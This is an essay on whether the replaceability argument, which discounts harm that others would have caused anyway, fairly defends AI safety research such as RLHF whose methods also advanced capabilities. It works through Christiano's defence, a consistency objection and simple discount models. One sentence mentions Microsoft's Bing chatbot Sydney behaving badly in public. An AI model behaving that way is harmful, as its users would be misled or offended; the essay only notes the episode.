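# Whether the replaceability argument proves too much when applied to AI safety research

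## What the replaceability argument says

Replaceability is the idea in ethics that an act does less good or harm than it appears to if other people would have done the same thing anyway. In AI safety research, people usually invoke it to defend work that has an unwelcome side effect. Suppose an AI safety team finds a way to train a language model to follow instructions and give fewer harmful answers, and publishes the method. The training also makes the model a more useful product, so companies adopt the method, earn more, and spend the money on larger models of the kind that worried the team in the first place. The team tells its critics that publishing the method did little harm because other groups were close to it and would have found it within months.

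Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The team was doing safety research, but its method also contributed to more capable AI. Such a contribution, intended or not, is a capability spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discuss much the same thing as "capabilities externalities". They imagine a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on some measure of safety. She might raise that score alone, or she might make the model better at reasoning and ordinary tasks, which raises the safety score too. They point out that training a model on what users prefer can easily have this wider effect, because users prefer smarter models. They do not call capability bad in itself, since a more capable system may also avoid some failures. The team in the example, however, accepts that the spillover does harm and disputes only how much of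 that harm it caused.

The counterfactual impact of an act is the difference between what happens if someone does it and what would have happened if they hadn't. Replaceability is the degree to which others would have brought about the same effect if this person, team or organisation had not acted. If a team publishes a method that rival groups were certain to publish the next day, its paper changes almost nothing. If the rivals had only an even chance of ever finding the method, the paper is responsible, in expectation, for about half of what it appears to have done.

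### Jobs, findings and systems

"Someone else would do it" can mean that another person would take the job, that another researcher would make the finding, or that another organisation would build the system. People often treat these as the same claim, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Suppose an AI company advertises a research post and receives four hundred applications. If the favourite withdraws, the company hires the runner-up within a week, so the job is highly replaceable. But the favourite had an odd idea about training that nobody else was pursuing, and the runner-up will spend the year on something different. No other company can afford to build the system the post was meant to serve, either.

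Suppose a small institute has found only one person willing to do a specialised job at the salary on offer. If she declines, the post stays empty. Two university groups are a few months away from the result she would have reached, so they will get there without her. Neither group could build anything large with it, and only the institute's industrial partner plans to.

A company may scrap a planned model, and a rival may release an equally capable one the following spring. The system was replaceable, but the rival used much more computing power and never found the compute-saving technique that an engineer at the first company had discovered. Her position had been vacant for two years before she filled it.

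Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a long queue of applicants is weak evidence that a result was about to appear elsewhere. The safety team's defence concerns the finding, so supporting it would require evidence of what other researchers were working on and how close they were to making it.

### The argument in career ethics

The argument is older than the dispute about AI spillovers, and philosophers first worked it out for jobs. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (William MacAskill, 2013; in print 2014) examines which careers do the most good. Its example is Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give two-thirds of it away. As a doctor she might save ten lives a week, but charity jobs are competitive, and the slightly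 less effective person hired in her place might save nine. By taking the post, Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week. Someone would replace her in the well-paid job too, but that person would keep nearly all of the money, so most of what she gives would not otherwise have been donated.

MacAskill combined this with other reasons for preferring donations to estimate a rough multiplier. Sophie's donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half of the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. On these figures, giving is 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times better than charity work. The one-half figure is a guess, and the multiplier depends heavily on it. The example of ten lives and nine would put the replaceable share at nine-tenths instead.

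He then applied the reasoning to harmful jobs. As an engineer at a petrochemical company, Sophie would contribute to carbon dioxide emissions, but her replacement would probably contribute at least as much and donate less. MacAskill argued that her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations reach. The argument depends on her doing no more harm than her replacement would. It is harder to make when her taking the job changes who is harmed, as it would if she speculated on wheat and made different trades from her replacement. In that case, he thought, she must either do less harm than her replacement or produce a benefit large enough to outweigh the harm she causes. He did not extend the defence to what he called reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.

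MacAskill applies the discount for replaceability to both good and harm. It lowers the number of saved lives credited to the charity doctor and the amount of emissions attributed to the engineer. Only the donations count in full, because nobody else would have made them.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, gave similar advice in its early years. Its article *The replaceability effect* uses the example of investment banking. Many people want such a job, so an idealist who plans to donate half her pay should compare herself with whoever would get the job instead, and that person would probably donate very little. The article is inconsistent about how much replaceability reduces the harm, which matters to a reader deciding whether to become a banker. Near the beginning, it describes the harm as "much smaller than you might first guess", but by the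 end the harm is only "somewhat less than it first appears".

Even the comparison with a single replacement is too simple. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis from the early days of 80,000 Hours, described a chain of replacements in which the person who would have had your job takes another one, which pushes someone else into a third. A full account has to include the effects of each step. *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, a blog post from outside 80,000 Hours, accepted counterfactual reasoning in general but called this use of it "highly suspect". Todd replied in the comments that people did misuse the idea to conclude that their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero, but that 80,000 Hours had never said so.

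He was less sure of that in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where he admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and had used the idea as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. He apologised for this and for being slow to correct it.

The organisation's view changed partly because it had seen how people used the argument. Some readers dismissed the harm a job does because someone else would do the job anyway. Others saw no point in joining a good charity for the same reason, and Todd worried that this had put people off working at effective organisations, including 80,000 Hours. Both groups assumed that replaceability cancels the whole effect of taking a job, when it reduces the effect by an unknown amount. If half of a job's effect would have happened anyway, the other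 half still counts, and it is still large when the job does a lot of harm.

The other part was evidence about hiring. Organisations often told 80,000 Hours that they found it hard to fill posts. Without the best candidate, an employer might hire nobody at that salary or settle for someone much worse. The displaced candidate, meanwhile, would do something else, perhaps something useful. Todd still held that people should count the difference they make, not merely the work they do themselves, but he was no longer confident that this difference is usually small. He also thought that there were moral reasons against doing harm that someone else would otherwise do, and practical ones, such as damage to one's character and reputation.

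Only some of this reasoning about jobs applies to research findings. Employers' trouble in recruiting is little guide to how soon a rival group would publish, because making a discovery doesn't depend on filling a vacancy. The chain of replacements carries over better, since researchers beaten to one result move on to another. The central complaint, that people assume a discount near 100 per cent without estimating it, applies to findings at least as well as to jobs.

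### The argument applied to RLHF

The best-documented application of the argument to safety research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model learns from these judgements to predict which answers people will like. The first model then learns, by trial and error, to give answers that the second predicts people will like. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

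Two months after that release, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that the work was useful because the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI systems (getting them to do what people want) involve humans evaluating what the systems do, and RLHF is a basic version of this. Researchers would find it hard to make progress on the harder problems, he argued, until someone had built the basic version and seen where it failed. He also noted that several more ambitious proposals use the same technical parts.

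Against this stood the charge that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano gave several answers, and only some of them concern replaceability. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected their spillover to be a small part of total progress. That could be true even if nobody stood ready to replace them. He also said that imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that other crude fixes could do much of the rest. On this view companies could have had most of the commercial effect without anyone rediscovering RLHF. Finally, as the technique grew more important commercially, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have developed it. (He thought, too, that progress held back by avoiding RLHF would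 partly return later in a more abrupt form.)

Christiano concluded that the early work on RLHF had significant value, and he was not persuaded by arguments that its net effect was negative. He did not claim that all RLHF research is good or that the spillover was zero. In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but outside the top ten.

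The longest dispute in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was about ChatGPT. One commenter thought that its success had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. The commenter also argued that the work was not bound to happen, since the only capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI to set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, whose founders and early staff came in large part from OpenAI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had caught on mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy to try, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

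They also disagreed about who counts as "someone else". Christiano pointed out that a team under John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, had built ChatGPT, and he was confident that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The commenter objected that Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have held back if safety researchers had argued that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. The commenter thought a better test would be RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. This seems fair, because if a safety researcher's replacements would be other safety researchers open to the same arguments, their readiness to do the work does not show that it would have gone ahead if the whole community had decided against it.

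In early 2023, while the discussion was still going on, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly in public. The commenter took this as a sign that the next best alternative to RLHF was not good enough to sell. But the belief that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF rested on an outsider's guess, and another reader thought the company had done its supervised training poorly. Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing about investment. Once it was clear that the commenter was counting all AI investment, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2 to 5 per cent. He put the resulting acceleration at a week or two and the effect of the release as a whole at one to four weeks, compared with the commenter's eight to sixteen. None of these estimates came from a detailed model.

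In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another reader objected to the structure of Christiano's defence. If people would have done RLHF anyway, the reader argued, then Christiano's own work on it "must have been net-neutral", and if they would not have, its capability spillover made it harmful. Christiano replied that a harmful spillover would still have to be weighed against the benefits, and that work others would eventually have done still has value because "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". However, doing RLHF sooner also brought its spillover forward.

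## The consistency objection

The consistency objection is that a researcher who discounts the spillover harm of a finding because others would soon have made it must discount its safety benefit in the same way. If rival groups were a few months away from the same finding, the world would have had both the harm and the benefit a few months later anyway.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the commenter who blamed ChatGPT for a surge in AI investment came close to stating this objection. The commenter recalled arguing for two years with people who thought RLHF work was worth doing. As the commenter remembered it, they had said then that the work plausibly, or even probably, would not happen without them, rather than that others would do it anyway. That is hard to reconcile with later defending the work on the grounds that RLHF was bound to happen. Christiano replied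 that he had always expected someone to do RLHF eventually, but had thought it worth doing early and worth steering people towards a cleaner and more flexible method than they might otherwise have settled for. On this account he did not change his position, but he concedes that part of the benefit was replaceable.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a forum post on research into s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), makes a similar argument. Some people rank this research below alignment research because, if alignment goes well, aligned AI systems can do it later. The post responds that OpenAI's alignment team was also planning to hand its work to AI systems, so the same discount should apply to alignment research. One reader agreed, replying that they already discounted alignment work "for exactly this reason". The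 post compares the benefits of two fields, whereas the consistency objection compares the benefit and harm of a single piece of work, but both call for applying the same discount to each side of the comparison.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, gives the example of Anselm, who defined God as the greatest conceivable being and concluded that God must exist, since existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. His reply gives us reason to think that Anselm made a mistake, but doesn't show where.

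In the comments on Scott Alexander's blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013), a reader asked why proving too much was called a fallacy when it looked like a valid technique, and Alexander agreed that the name was confusing. The technique is to point out the fallacy in the argument under attack. Another reader explained that if a claim A implies both B and C, and C is false, then A is false and can no longer support B.

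The safety team argues that its paper did little harm because others would soon have caused the spillover anyway. A parallel argument concludes that the paper did little good, since others would soon have produced the safety benefit too. If the team cannot accept that conclusion, it has to find the fault in the argument. Mizrahi distinguishes three possible faults: the reasoning may be invalid, a premise may be false, or the premises may only weakly support the conclusion.

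The reasoning is probably sound, since it is close to true by definition that an act has little counterfactual impact on something that would have happened anyway (though how much "soon" matters is a separate problem). The problem is more likely to be a false premise. But in his schema, Mizrahi infers too quickly that if the parallel argument has a false premise, the original must have one too, even though the two arguments have different premises. Companies could have been about to produce the same spillover while no one was about to produce the same safety benefit. The objector therefore needs a further reason to think that the two claims are either both true or both false.

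The objection fits this dispute best as a charge that the claim of replaceability is weakly supported. Often a team's only evidence that a finding was replaceable is an impression that other groups were close to it. A team that would not trust this impression as evidence that its safety work was pointless has no better reason to trust it as evidence that the finding did little harm.

### The weak form and the strong form

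The numbered version below is a reconstruction from these exchanges.

1. A piece of safety research produces a safety benefit and a spillover harm.
2. The researcher counts only a small part of the harm, because others would soon have caused the rest.
3. Anyone who leaves out the share of a harm that others would have caused must also leave out the share of a benefit that others would have produced.
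4. Others would have produced about the same share of the benefit as of the harm.
5. So the researcher may count only a small part of the benefit.
6. But safety research of this kind is worth a great deal.
7. So something above is wrong, and the mistake is the rule of counting only what others would not have done.

The weak form of the objection stops after the third step. It requires the researcher to ask what would have happened otherwise for both the benefit and the harm, but the answers may differ. At the end of the forum post on s-risks, for example, its author still thought that alignment work was probably more likely to make a difference than work on s-risks, and complained only that people exaggerated the gap.

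The weak form is hard to reject. MacAskill and 80,000 Hours both followed it when they wrote about jobs. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it to benefits in AI research, writing that safety research should improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default". A safety team that accepts this test for the benefit and invokes replaceability for the harm is at least consistent.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano himself wrote that the argument he found most compelling against the work's impact was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with models of GPT-3's generation and seemed to have started working only later. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to do RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help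 a human judge, to show promise with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of roughly a hundred.

The strong form uses all seven steps to reject the standard itself, on the ground that the standard makes safety research nearly worthless. This is a mistake, because the standard produces that result only when combined with an estimate that others would have done nearly everything. The estimate is much easier to give up than the standard, and 80,000 Hours gave it up for jobs in 2015. Giving up the standard would also conflict with MacAskill's argument that every moral theory should recognise making a difference as one important consideration, even if some theories add others.

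The strong form also doesn't help the safety team. If replaceability should not reduce the benefit, it should not reduce the harm either, and the team loses its original defence. It would then have to show that the full benefit exceeds the full harm.

The objection also requires the opponent to accept the sixth step, that safety research is worth a great deal. Mizrahi quotes J. W. Gilbart's 1857 logic textbook, in which an argument proves too much if it also proves points "that neither of the disputants admit to be true". Someone can accept the fifth step and stop there if they think that most safety research accomplishes little, or that each project is replaceable but the field as a whole is not.

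The objection has no force at all against a researcher who never mentions replaceability. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, rejects the idea of halting alignment research, and its reasons are that badly aligned systems already hurt people, that criminals could exploit systems without safeguards more easily, and that alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less human oversight. None of these reasons depends on what other researchers would have done. (The harm in that case is deliberate misuse, which is different from capability spillover.)

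### What a single discount can and cannot change

Let B be the safety benefit of a piece of research and C its spillover harm, both before any discount and measured in the same units. Let r_B be the share of the benefit that others would have produced, and r_C the share of the harm. The difference the research makes is then

(1 − r_B)B − (1 − r_C)C.

If the two discounts are equal, we can call both of them r, and the expression simplifies to

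(1 − r)(B − C).

If r is below 1, the factor (1 − r) is positive, so the result has the same sign as B − C. A uniform discount therefore shrinks a project's net benefit or harm, but cannot turn a good project into a bad one or vice versa. The project makes no difference only if r = 1.

This helps with the dilemma that one reader put to Christiano, that his work was neutral if people would have done RLHF anyway and harmful if they would not. The first half assumes r = 1, which is a far stronger claim than that people would have done it eventually. The second half assumes r = 0 and also takes for granted the point in dispute, that the spillover outweighed the benefit. Christiano replied in part that, by the same reasoning, scaling up language models would not affect when AI with general human-level abilities arrived, because people would have scaled them up for other purposes. He took this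 to be plainly wrong.

Now suppose that B = 10 and C = 15. With these invented numbers, the project does more harm than good before we consider replaceability.

| Discount on benefit | Discount on harm | Benefit counted | Harm counted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 | +8.5 |

The weak form rules out discounting only the harm, which would turn a project worth −5 into one worth +8.5. With a discount of 0.8 on both sides, the project is still harmful, but much less so. A researcher who used the uniform discount could truthfully say that the paper made things only slightly worse, but that is a weak defence of a paper meant to make them better.

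The row with discounts of 0.8 and 0.9 should worry both sides, because a difference of a tenth is enough to change the sign of the net value. In general, the net value is positive if (1 − r_C)/(1 − r_B) is less than B/C. The two terms in the first ratio are the shares of the harm and the benefit that others would not have produced. With these values of B and C, a discount of 0.5 on the benefit requires a discount above about 0.67 on the harm for the net value to be positive. If the benefit's discount is 0.8, the harm's must exceed about 0.87, and if it is 0.95, about 0.967. The more replaceable both the benefit and the harm are, the smaller the difference in discounts needed to change the sign. It seems unlikely that anyone could estimate to within two percentage points what rival laboratories would have done, so a researcher who claims that a finding was almost certain to appear elsewhere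 must also accept that the sign of its net effect is very hard to know.

Unequal discounts can also weaken the case for safety research. A project with benefit B = 10 and harm C = 4 looks clearly worthwhile, but if others would have produced nine-tenths of the benefit and only half of the harm, its net value is 1 − 2 = −1. Safety researchers who look for reasons to think r_C is higher than r_B should look equally hard for reasons to think it is lower.

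Even if the researcher applies the same discount to benefit and harm in each case, the sign of the research's value can change when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a technique has an even chance of becoming commercially important. If it does, the spillover harm is 30, and r is 0.9 because companies would have wanted the technique badly. If it doesn't, there is no spillover and r is 0.5. The benefit is 10 in either case. The average harm is 15, so the undiscounted value is −5, as before. With the discount, the research is worth 0.1 × (10 − 30) = −2 if the technique takes off and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it doesn't, for an average of +1.5. The sign changes because, averaged over the two cases, the effective discount is 0.7 on the benefit and 0.9 on the harm.

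Christiano's remark that RLHF became more "overdetermined" as its commercial importance grew could support this kind of argument, but only with the further assumption that the safety benefit does not depend on commercial success in the way the harm does. If the benefit is instead 20 when the technique takes off and nothing otherwise, perhaps because a safety method helps only when companies use it, the average value is −0.5, which is negative again.

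### Choosing between projects

A discount that is uniform within each project can still change which project a researcher should choose, because some projects are more replaceable than others. Suppose the first project has B = 10, C = 4 and r = 0.8 for both effects. It is worth 6 before the discount, and its counterfactual value is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A second project has B = 3, no spillover and r = 0.2, so it is worth 3 before the discount and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 after it. The discount takes the first project from twice the value of the second to half. The first would still be better only if its own discount were below 0.6.

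So the weak form matters in practice even to a researcher who is confident that B exceeds C. If a company will develop a technique for its own product anyway, a safety team may do more good by working on something nobody else will do, even if that work looks less impressive. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the second project for another reason, since they advise safety researchers to avoid adding to general capabilities so that their effect on safety is less mixed. When C is zero, there is no harm to discount, so the consistency question does not arise, though replaceability still reduces the benefit.

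The same point applies to the resources a project uses. The formula includes only the benefit and the spillover, but a project also takes money and people's time. Replaceability does not reduce the value of what those resources could have done elsewhere if nobody would otherwise have spent them on the same work. Suppose the first project uses resources that would have produced 2 units of good elsewhere. Before the discount, its net value is 6 − 2 = 4. After the discount, it is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, and the team would have done better to spend the resources elsewhere. The strong form of the objection supports at most the conclusion that highly replaceable safety research can be a waste of effort even when its benefits outweigh its spillover.

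### Joint findings

Nothing so far shows that r_B and r_C must be equal, or even close. The best argument that they must be concerns joint findings, in which one result or technique produces both the safety benefit and the capability spillover. RLHF is an obvious candidate for such a finding.

Let p be the chance that someone else would have made the finding. If that person's discovery would have had the same benefit B and harm C, then without the original team the expected benefit would have been pB and the expected harm pC. The team's net contribution is therefore (1 − p)B − (1 − p)C, which discounts the benefit and the harm by the same fraction, p, because a single rediscovery would have produced both. The team cannot say that the rival was nearly certain to find the harmful technique and unlikely to find the beneficial one, because they are the same technique. This also gives the reason,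 missing from Mizrahi's schema, to think that the claims about harm and benefit are either both true or both false.

The natural reply is that the rediscoverer might have used the technique differently. A company might have built it into a product and published nothing, or skipped the follow-up research that gave the technique much of its value for safety. Let s_B be the share of the benefit that would have followed from the rediscovery, and s_C the share of the harm. The discounts are then r_B = p × s_B and r_C = p × s_C, which may differ.

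Take the earlier project with B = 10 and C = 15, and suppose the chance of rediscovery is 0.9. If the rediscoverer would have behaved exactly like the original team, the project is worth −0.5. If the rediscoverer would have caused all of the harm but only half of the benefit, the benefit's discount falls to 0.45 and the project is worth 5.5 − 1.5 = 4. A modest difference in what people do with a technique can therefore make the team's defence succeed if rediscovery was likely. At a chance of 0.3, the reply fails for this project, because the result is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 even if the rediscoverer would have caused all of the harm and none of the benefit.

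Secrecy could also reverse the effect. A company that keeps a technique secret may give its own customers most of the safety benefit while denying its competitors the boost to their products. If a secretive rediscoverer would have produced 80 per cent of the benefit and 40 per cent of the harm, again with a 0.9 chance of rediscovery, the original team's open publication is worth 2.8 − 9.6 = −6.8, which is worse than its value of −5 with no discount at all. The benefit's discount can even exceed 1, if the rediscoverer would have made a safer version than the team did. 80,000 Hours noted the equivalent for jobs, where someone who does visibly good work can still have a negative impact if their replacement would have done better.

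The case for RLHF therefore depends on whether the version that safety researchers built, compared with the likely alternative, helped safety more than capabilities. Christiano argued that it was cleaner and more flexible, and that a cruder method might have offered no way to adjust what the model was trained to aim for. But in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* the commenter cited the same flexibility as a reason to think RLHF mattered commercially. It let a company control a chatbot's behaviour in detail and stop it from making controversial remarks, which the commenter called the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. If both are right, the better version increased both the benefit and the spillover, which does little to support Christiano's defence. His other point, that starting early let researchers move on to the next problem, does distinguish the safety team from a company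 that would have stopped once its product worked. By his own account, however, much of that later research had to wait for larger models.

A stronger reply to the argument from joint findings is that, even without rediscovery, the harm might have come about through a different technique that lacked the safety benefit. Christiano's example was imitation learning. Suppose the chance that someone else would have rediscovered RLHF was only 0.5, but that if nobody had, substitutes would still have produced 80 per cent of the spillover. The discount on the harm is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while the discount on the benefit is still 0.5. With a benefit of B = 10 and a harm of C = 15, the project is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, even though the finding is joint.

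The consistency objection applies to this reply too, because substitutes might have supplied part of the benefit. Christiano wrote in the same post that most of the problems RLHF can address can also be addressed in "other hackier ways". He was answering the charge that RLHF lets people cover up deeper faults in a model, but his remark also implies that RLHF deserves less credit for fixing those problems. If substitutes would have provided 60 per cent of the benefit, the discounts are 0.8 and 0.9 and the project is worth +0.5. At 80 per cent, both discounts are 0.9 and it is worth −0.5. Christiano's case is therefore stronger for benefits that the cruder methods could not have provided, such as what researchers learned from building RLHF and the later methods that use the same technical parts.

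## Whether safety work is harder to replace than capabilities work

To defend its paper, the safety team needs a reason to think that other people would have caused the paper's harm more readily than they would have produced its benefit. The best-known asymmetry of this kind is financial. Companies earn more from more capable models, so they pay many people to look for ways to build them. If a safety team's method has a commercial use, somebody at one of these companies was probably already looking for it, or for something else that does the same job. Results that only make AI safer often have no paying customer, so fewer people look for them. Without the team's paper, the capabilities spillover would probably have arrived from elsewhere, while the safety benefit might not have.

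Hendrycks and Mazeika give several reasons why researchers may neglect a safety problem. It may concern rare disasters, harm to people outside the sale, or dangers far in the future. A company that buys a chatbot soon notices if it gives customers wrong answers, but is less likely to pay for evidence about how the model would behave in a crisis that has never happened. The problem may also need skills that most researchers lack, or not seem respectable. Hendrycks had met this last difficulty when he and three others wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics. He later explained in a forum post that many academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

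In a simple model, the number of groups looking for a result can determine whether a project does more good than harm. Suppose each group has a 5 per cent chance of finding the result within some period, independently of the others. If n groups are looking, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.10 for two groups and 0.87 for forty. Suppose also that, in the earlier project with B = 10 and C = 15, two other groups are looking for something with the same safety benefit and forty for something with the same commercial effect. The benefit is then discounted by about 10 per cent and the harm by about 87 per cent, which raises the project's value from −5 to about +7.

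But this treats the benefit and the harm as separate discoveries, and the case for equal discounts was strongest when a single finding brought both. If half of the methods that the forty commercial groups might find would also bring the safety benefit, the discount on the benefit rises from 0.10 to about 0.67, and the project is worth about 1.35. If all of them would, the discount on the benefit is 0.88, slightly higher than the discount on the harm, and the project is worth about −0.8. So the team has to show both that many more people work on capabilities and that what those people would have found would have done less for safety.

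The model also overestimates the effect of having more groups. Groups that read the same papers and recruit from the same universities tend to have the same ideas and blind spots, so forty of them find less than forty independent groups would.

### The size of the field

Nobody has a reliable census of safety researchers. Organisations known for AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The comparable estimate for 2022 was about 400. These figures come from lists of organisations and rough estimates of their staff, based largely on their websites. They are probably too low, because they leave out many academics and company employees whose organisations don't advertise their safety research. The 2025 count lists ten researchers at one university centre, but someone who works there put the number nearer eighteen.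 Other errors inflate the figures, because broad policy institutes employ many people whose work has little to do with advanced AI.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, based on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. She likened the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to their spending on making systems more powerful.

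Publication counts are much larger. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), put the number of articles related to AI safety at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312 per cent over that period but made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* covers 2019 to 2024 and credits authors in the United States with 11,829 articles, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over those years and American output by 66 per cent.

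ETO uses a classifier to identify safety articles. To train it, ETO wrote rules of thumb for recognising safety research, based on keywords and other clues, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74 per cent of the articles they picked out. The labels these rules produced became the training data. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives, and the data cover only public work with English titles and abstracts. Unpublished company research is missing, and most of it is probably about capabilities, so safety's true share may be below 2 per cent.

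The two kinds of count measure different things. Forty-five thousand articles in six years is 7,500 a year, or about seven for every person in the 2025 staff count. Most of the articles must come from people the staff count leaves out, many of whom might not call themselves safety researchers.

Both kinds of count support the claim that far more people work on capabilities than on safety. But they are weak evidence about how replaceable the work behind a particular finding is, because that depends on how many people were looking for the same finding. Some safety topics have become crowded. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers grew more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, and the largest safety topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A safety researcher working on a popular question in interpretability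 may have more close rivals than a capabilities researcher with an unusual idea about training.

### Dilution

The small size of the safety field also supports a separate argument about dilution, which is that a new worker makes less proportional difference to a larger field even if they take nobody else's place. A worker who joins a safety field of 1,000 enlarges it by 0.1 per cent, while one who joins a capabilities field of 50,000 enlarges it by 0.002 per cent. (These are round numbers for illustration, although the smaller field is about the size of the 2025 staff count.)

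How much dilution matters depends on how progress responds to extra people. If fifty times as many people make fifty times as much progress, a worker adds the same amount in either field and the percentages are irrelevant. If progress grows with the square root of the number of people, a worker adds about seven times as much in the smaller field. If it grows with the logarithm, a worker adds fifty times as much there. In the comments under *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd argued that most fields have diminishing returns, so that the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. If that is also true of research, a worker adds more in the smaller field, though perhaps not fifty times more.

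Suppose a safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher does. On the illustrative figures, she adds 0.1 per cent to safety work and 0.0002 per cent to capabilities work. The first percentage is 500 times the second, so she does net harm only if a given percentage increase in capabilities work does more than 500 times as much harm as the same increase in safety work does good. Christiano made a similar point about the small number of safety researchers. The consistency objection does not apply to this argument, because the argument does not discount either contribution for what others would have done.

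The argument's weakness is that it measures progress by headcount. Companies improve their models largely by spending more on computing power, which headcount does not include. Researchers also differ enormously in how much they achieve. A safety researcher whose method goes into every commercial chatbot has contributed far more to capabilities than a tenth of what a typical capabilities researcher contributes, so the assumption fails in the cases that worry critics most. And a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case an extra worker may add very little.

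### Replacing a worker and replacing an idea

A safety researcher whose ideas nobody else would have had may still be easy to replace as an employee. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) asked how many jobs an occupation gains when one more person is willing to do it. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the newcomer lowers pay very slightly, so employers hire slightly more people, and some who would have worked there at the old pay go elsewhere. The occupation therefore gains between zero and one job.

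The result depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase their hiring when pay falls by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls when pay falls by 1 per cent. Suppose N people work in the field, one more person joins the pool, and pay falls by a small fraction x. Employers then want N × e_d × x more workers, and N × e_s × x of the existing workers leave. The newcomer must fill either a new job or one that somebody has left, so

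1 = N × e_d × x + N × e_s × x.

The number of new jobs is the first term on the right, which works out as

e_d / (e_s + e_d).

Let e_s be 1. In a field with few funded posts, where e_d might be 0.25, one more willing worker adds 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 of a job. In an expanding field where e_d is 1, the same worker adds 0.5. These values are again only illustrative, but the first field could be AI safety and the second capabilities research. In that case, someone else would have supplied four-fifths of the labour the safety newcomer appears to add, compared with half for the capabilities newcomer.

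None of this affects the incentive asymmetry, which concerns whether anyone else would have had the newcomer's ideas. The labour-market model does not cover this, because it treats all workers in a field as roughly interchangeable.

The claim that safety workers are easier to replace is uncertain even if it is only about the number of jobs. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suggests that someone who enters the charity sector may add between 0.5 and 1 job, because people who strongly want to work there are slow to leave when pay falls. Safety researchers may be similar. If their elasticity of supply, e_s, is 0.25 instead of 1, a newcomer adds 0.5 of a job in the field with few posts, the same as in the expanding field. But a newcomer may add no jobs if the number of training places is fixed or pay is fixed above the market level. A grant that pays for exactly three posts has much the same effect.

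Economists can't give precise values for these elasticities. According to 80,000 Hours, one study of how many nurses a hospital attracts by paying more found an elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8, while another found 0.1. In a field where the elasticity of demand (e_d) was 1, supply elasticities from 0.1 to 3.8 would mean that one more worker adds about 0.2 to 0.9 of a job. Todd, commenting under *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave a similar range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

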